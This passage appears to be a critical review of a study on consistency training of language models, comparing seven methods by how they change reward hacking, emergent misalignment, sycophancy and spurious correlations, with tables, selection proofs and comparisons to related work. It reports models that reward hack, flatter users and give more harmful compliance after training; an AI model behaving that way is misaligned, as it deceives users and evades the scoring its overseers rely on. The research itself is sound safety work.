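Five of the methods work this way, and differ only in how they produce the answers, or labels:

- Self-Confidence samples three responses and keeps the one to which the model gives the highest average log-probability per token.
- Diverse-Decoding generates three responses with different search procedures and lets a separate ranking model choose.
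- Multi-View asks for a direct answer, a reasoned answer and one in a structured data format, and keeps the direct answer if it agrees with at least one of the others.
- Self-Refinement has the model write a draft and then improve it.
- Self-Rewarding has the model score its own answer from 0 to 5 and trains it on the answer with the score attached.

The other two methods, BCT and ACT, use no labels and train on pairs of clean and wrapped prompts. Both differ from the versions that Irpan and colleagues used. Africa and Mani computed the anchor with the model's current weights and a stop-gradient, so it could drift during training, as it does in Unsupervised Data Augmentation. Their BCT also matched next-word probabilities on the final tokens shared by the two sequences, instead of fine-tuning on a stored response.

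### Counting the runs that improved

Africa and Mani mainly report the share of runs in which misbehaviour fell, rather than the average change, because results varied so much between runs. Diverse-Decoding, for example, reduced reward hacking by an average of 27.7 percentage points, but the standard deviation was 28.6 points, and about a fifth of the runs got worse. If a method had no systematic effect, about half of its runs should improve, and a binomial test can check whether the actual share differs from that.

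The measure counts a one-point fall the same as a fifty-point fall, and it counts a run that doesn't change as a failure to improve. The test also assumes that the runs are independent, although many of them repeat the same starting model with a different seed.

The detailed tables cover 682 runs. The main text gives 602, apparently because that figure includes 80 runs for BCT and ACT combined instead of 80 for each.

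### Effects on each misbehaviour

Each cell gives the average change in percentage points, then the share of runs that improved. The results are for models with 7 to 20 billion parameters.

| Method | Reward hacking | Emergent misalignment | Spurious correlation | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Confidence | −2.8 / 44% | 0.0 / 45% | +2.2 / 28% | +4.2 / 12% |
| Diverse-Decoding | −27.7 / 80% | +0.2 / 38% | −3.9 / 61% | −1.7 / 42% |
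| Multi-View | −2.0 / 44% | −1.4 / 74% | +2.5 / 36% | +4.2 / 20% |
| Self-Refinement | −11.6 / 80% | −5.3 / 76% | +0.1 / 48% | +7.8 / 24% |
| Self-Rewarding | −1.5 / 40% | −1.9 / 68% | −2.7 / 60% | +6.0 / 24% |
| ACT | −55.2 / 100% | −17.2 / 95% | +9.5 / 30% | +18.8 / 10% |
| BCT | −48.5 / 95% | −17.5 / 95% | −13.2 / 70% | +10.0 / 35% |

Across all methods, including runs on the 70-billion-parameter models, emergent misalignment fell in 72% of runs, reward hacking in 63%, and sycophancy in only 25%. Spurious correlations improved in half the runs, the rate expected by chance.

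Only six of the 28 combinations of method and misbehaviour remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. ACT and BCT each reduced both reward hacking and emergent misalignment, and ACT and Self-Confidence each increased sycophancy. BCT's 10-point rise in sycophancy is uncertain, because sycophancy fell in 7 of its 20 runs and a method with no effect would produce a split at least this uneven about a quarter of the time.

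### Ability scores near chance

The reductions under ACT and BCT look much less impressive given how poorly the models scored on ability tests. On MMLU, models trained with ACT averaged 28.2% and those trained with BCT 25.7%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, while those trained with the five label-generating methods averaged 52–53%. On GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, ACT averaged 5.0% and BCT 1.5%, compared with 21–29% for the other methods. Guessing would also give 25% on GPQA, so scores this low suggest that the models often gave no recognizable answer.

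Lost ability alone could produce some of the safety results, although Africa and Mani describe the overall outcome as trading capability for safety. A model that writes nonsense doesn't exploit a scoring rule, so its reward hacking falls. In the sycophancy test, a judge decides whether the model agreed with the user's wrong answer or corrected it, and a model that can no longer do the arithmetic will rarely correct anyone. The emergent misalignment test is less affected because it excludes incoherent responses.

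The size of the loss is unclear because the tables give no MMLU or GPQA scores from before consistency training. The tables also conflict with one another. A breakdown by model gives average MMLU scores of 24.9% for Mistral 7B and 28.5% for gpt-oss-20b, which is impossible if every label-generating method averaged more than 52% on the same runs. For those methods, average MMLU barely changed between the first and last pass over the training data (38.51% and 38.54%), but this comparison would miss any earlier damage.

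### Brittle and stable behaviour

Africa and Mani explain the pattern by how stable each misbehaviour is. A reward hack depends on the details of a task, so a model may cheat differently from one attempt to the next, while agreeing with the user works almost anywhere. Consistency training would then suppress the unstable reward hacks and reinforce the stable habit of agreeing with the user.

As evidence, they compared the labels that an 8-billion-parameter model and a 70-billion-parameter model produced for the same prompts. The symmetric KL divergence between the two models' labels was about ten times higher for reward hacking than for sycophancy. Sycophantic responses followed a fixed pattern of validation and praise, while reward hacks varied widely.

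This supports the explanation only indirectly, because a difference between two models isn't the same as instability within one of them. Emergent misalignment also doesn't fit the explanation neatly, because most methods suppressed it even though the paper's appendix defines it as coherent, goal-directed misbehaviour.

Larger models complicate the account further. At 70 billion parameters, reward hacking rose in all ten runs, by an average of 23 points, while emergent misalignment fell in all ten, by 22 points. Africa and Mani suggest that larger models hack more coherently, which makes the behaviour stable. That may be right, but they inferred it after seeing the result, and each combination of model, method and misbehaviour at this size had only one seed.

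### Selecting the highest-scoring response

Several of the methods generate a few responses and keep the one with the best score, such as the most confident. Africa and Mani proved when this selection makes misbehaviour more common. Let η(s) be the probability that a response with score s is misaligned. If a method draws k independent responses and keeps the one with the highest score, S_max, then

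P(selected response is misaligned) = E[ η(S_max) ]

The highest of k scores tends to be higher than a single random score, so if η rises with the score, selection makes misaligned labels more common, and increasingly so as k grows. If η falls with the score, selection makes them rarer.

Suppose a model agrees with a user's mistake 60% of the time and corrects it 40% of the time, and the method draws two responses.

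- If agreement always scores higher, the method selects a correction only when both responses are corrections. This happens 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the time, so 84% of the labels are sycophantic.
- If correction always scores higher, only 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the labels are sycophantic.
- If the score is unrelated to sycophancy, the share stays at 60%.

Most of the measured curves were closest to the last case, with η varying by less than ten points across the range of scores. For Diverse-Decoding on reward hacking in a 70-billion-parameter model, η ranged from 47% to 56%. If η were 47% for the lower half of the scores and 56% for the upper half, the average would be 51.5%. The better of two responses comes from the upper half three times in four, so selection would raise the rate to only 53.8%. An increase of about two points can't explain changes of 20 points or more.

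Varying k, the number of responses, led to the same conclusion. On Llama 3.1 8B, Self-Rewarding reduced reward hacking by 22.0% with one response and no selection, but had no effect with eight. Diverse-Decoding reduced it by 14.6% with one response and increased it by 9.8% with two. These are probably relative changes, because the starting rate in this test was only 22.78%.

Africa and Mani therefore attribute most of the effect to a shift in the training distribution, which they define as

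E[ KL( Q || P ) ]

where P is the model's own distribution of responses to a prompt and Q is the distribution of labels. The idea is plausible, because fine-tuning a model on random samples from P gives it no push in any direction on average. Training has a systematic effect only if the labels differ from the model's usual output, for instance because the method asked for a revised draft or sampled at a lower temperature. But the formula measures only the size of the shift, so it can't predict whether behaviour will improve or get worse. The evidence for it comes largely from ruling out selection.

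### Training on the model's own greedy answers

Greedy self-training is a control that uses no consistency method. The model gives one answer to each prompt, always choosing the most likely next token, and then trains on those answers. Reward hacking fell by 7.1 points and emergent misalignment by 0.8, with improvements in 70% and 80% of runs respectively. Self-Confidence, Multi-View and Self-Rewarding did no better on reward hacking, so their scoring or filtering apparently added nothing there.

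Greedy answers could suppress brittle behaviour. Suppose a model hacks 76% of the time, split equally among ten different hacks, and gives the same honest answer the other 24%. Each hack has a probability of only 7.6%, so the greedy label is the honest answer. If the model instead agreed with the user 76% of the time, always in the same words, the greedy label would be sycophantic.

The sycophancy result doesn't fit this pattern, because greedy self-training changed sycophancy by only −0.7 points. Africa and Mani conclude that the selection and refinement steps cause the increase in sycophancy. Their evidence is limited because only Multi-View differed significantly from the control in paired comparisons, and most of the other methods also sampled at a higher temperature. The flat score curves also make selection an unlikely cause, so the increase remains largely unexplained.

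The pattern was similar when a separately trained reward model chose the labels. Sycophancy fell in only 2 of 20 runs, though the average increase was just 1.5 points. Developers commonly use reward models to choose training responses, so this result may matter beyond consistency training.

### Labels from other models

Africa and Mani also replaced some of the labels for reward hacking on Llama 3.1 8B with responses from other models. The table gives the change in reward hacking, again probably in relative terms.

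| Labels replaced | With an 8-billion-parameter model's labels | With a 70-billion-parameter model's labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | −19.5% | −24.9% |
| 25% | −27.8% | −11.7% |
| 50% | −39.0% | −2.4% |

Labels from the stronger model made the training less effective. The researchers suggest those labels may have been too different from the model's own output. It isn't clear which weaker model they used, because the main text names the instruction-tuned version and the appendix names the base version. In the first row, where no labels are replaced, the two conditions should be identical, but their results differ by more than five points, which gives a sense of how noisy the results are.

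### Base and instruction-tuned models

Africa and Mani compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, averaging over the five label-generating methods. A base model is trained only to predict text, and instruction tuning then trains it to follow instructions, usually including reinforcement learning from human feedback.

| Misbehaviour | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
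| Sycophancy | +19.8 | −0.2 |
| Reward hacking | −16.0 | −14.9 |
| Emergent misalignment | −2.6 | −0.3 |
| Spurious correlation | −0.3 | +1.8 |

This greatly narrows the sycophancy finding for these methods. Sycophancy rose by about 4.1 points on average across the five smaller models. If the base Llama model's runs are the same as those in the main results, that model accounts for nearly all of the increase, and the other four averaged only about +0.2 points. At least two of those four, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B, also appear to be base models, so a lack of instruction tuning may not be enough to cause the problem.

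The comparison leaves out BCT and ACT, so it doesn't show whether instruction tuning would also prevent their larger increases.

Africa and Mani credit the protection to human feedback, but the instruction-tuned model had also gone through supervised fine-tuning. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) examined three families of open models after each stage of training and found that sycophancy arises mainly in pre-training and supervised fine-tuning. Identifying which stage protects a model would require testing each one separately.

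Africa and Mani's advice is sensible in either case. They recommend reducing sycophancy before consistency training and testing the model for attacks both before and after it.

### Harmful compliance after training

StrongREJECT scores responses to forbidden requests from 0 to 1, according to how much specific and convincing harmful help they give. The average score rose from 0.003 before consistency training to 0.113 afterwards, and the score increased in 489 of 494 runs. The main text correctly treats this as a rise in harmful compliance, but one passage in the appendix treats higher scores as safer and calls the change an improvement.

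The training prompts weren't jailbreaks, so this is a side effect that the tests of each induced misbehaviour would not have detected. The score is still small in absolute terms. The starting score is also suspiciously low for a group that included base models, which have had no refusal training. Narrow fine-tuning may have left some models unable to write any useful answer, and later training on ordinary responses could have restored that ability.

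The same caution applies to low scores. BCT had the best average of the seven methods, 0.015, but its models scored at chance on MMLU.

### Why Google DeepMind got a different result

Irpan and colleagues found that BCT and ACT reduced sycophancy in most of the models they tested. Africa and Mani attribute the difference to the anchor, which is the model's behaviour on the clean prompt. Ordinary chat models usually give a non-sycophantic answer to the clean prompt, whereas the sycophantic model organisms often misbehaved on it too.

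Suppose a model refuses a harmful request with probability c on the clean prompt and w on the wrapped prompt. If BCT without filtering matches the two perfectly, the refusal rate on the wrapped prompt moves from w to c, so training helps only if c is greater than w. For example, a model that refuses 95% of clean prompts and 12% of wrapped ones becomes much safer, but one that refuses 30% of clean prompts and 40% of wrapped ones becomes less safe.

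The filter Irpan and colleagues used for jailbreaks avoids this because it keeps only requests the model refused in clean form and answered in wrapped form. But it leaves less data for a badly behaved model. If the two responses were independent, it would keep about 84% of the prompts in the first case (0.95 × 0.88) and 18% in the second (0.30 × 0.60).

Filtering also requires a person or a judge model to recognize bad behaviour. It is fairly easy to tell whether a model refused a clearly harmful request, but harder to tell whether it was sycophantic on a question with no agreed answer. *Position* (2026), which argues for training language models to be self-consistent, treats sycophancy as a failure of invariance and cites Africa and Mani's result as a caveat.

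A model trained to misbehave can still supply a good anchor if it behaves well in some contexts. The conditional misalignment experiments in which BCT succeeded relied on this. In *Sealing conditional misalignment in inoculation prompting*, Gautam and Shah report that a prompt telling the original models to be malicious made 60.1% of their responses misaligned on average. After inoculation prompting and BCT, the figure was about 11–17%.

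The same thing may partly explain why BCT and ACT reduced emergent misalignment in Africa and Mani's study. The financial questions in the first phase included a line in which the user welcomed large risks, and the clean prompts left it out. The models may therefore have behaved better on the clean prompts, which would have made the anchor safer than the one for sycophancy.

### When an ordinary model's anchor is wrong

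Even a well-behaved model sometimes answers a clean prompt incorrectly. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* tested what happens when the user's suggestion is right. The researchers trained two ordinary instruction-tuned models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, with BCT, ACT, attention matching and rate matching. All four methods made both models less likely to follow a wrong suggestion of the kind used in training.

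However, the suggestion was correct in 239 of the 1,213 training questions. Gemma's clean-prompt answer disagreed with it in 144 of these cases and Llama's in 114, so BCT trained the models to keep these wrong answers.

Training reduced the influence of correct suggestions about as much as that of wrong ones. On questions the models got wrong without help, the drop in how often they followed correct suggestions ranged from 2 percentage points smaller to 7 points larger than the drop for wrong ones. Most earlier tests would have missed this because they used only wrong suggestions.

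The researchers then tried to improve the anchor by using the correct answers. They kept the model's answer when it was right, replaced it when it was wrong and the user was right, and dropped the remaining questions. The models retained more of their willingness to accept correct suggestions but became less resistant to wrong ones, so an accurate anchor was not enough to teach them when to trust the user.
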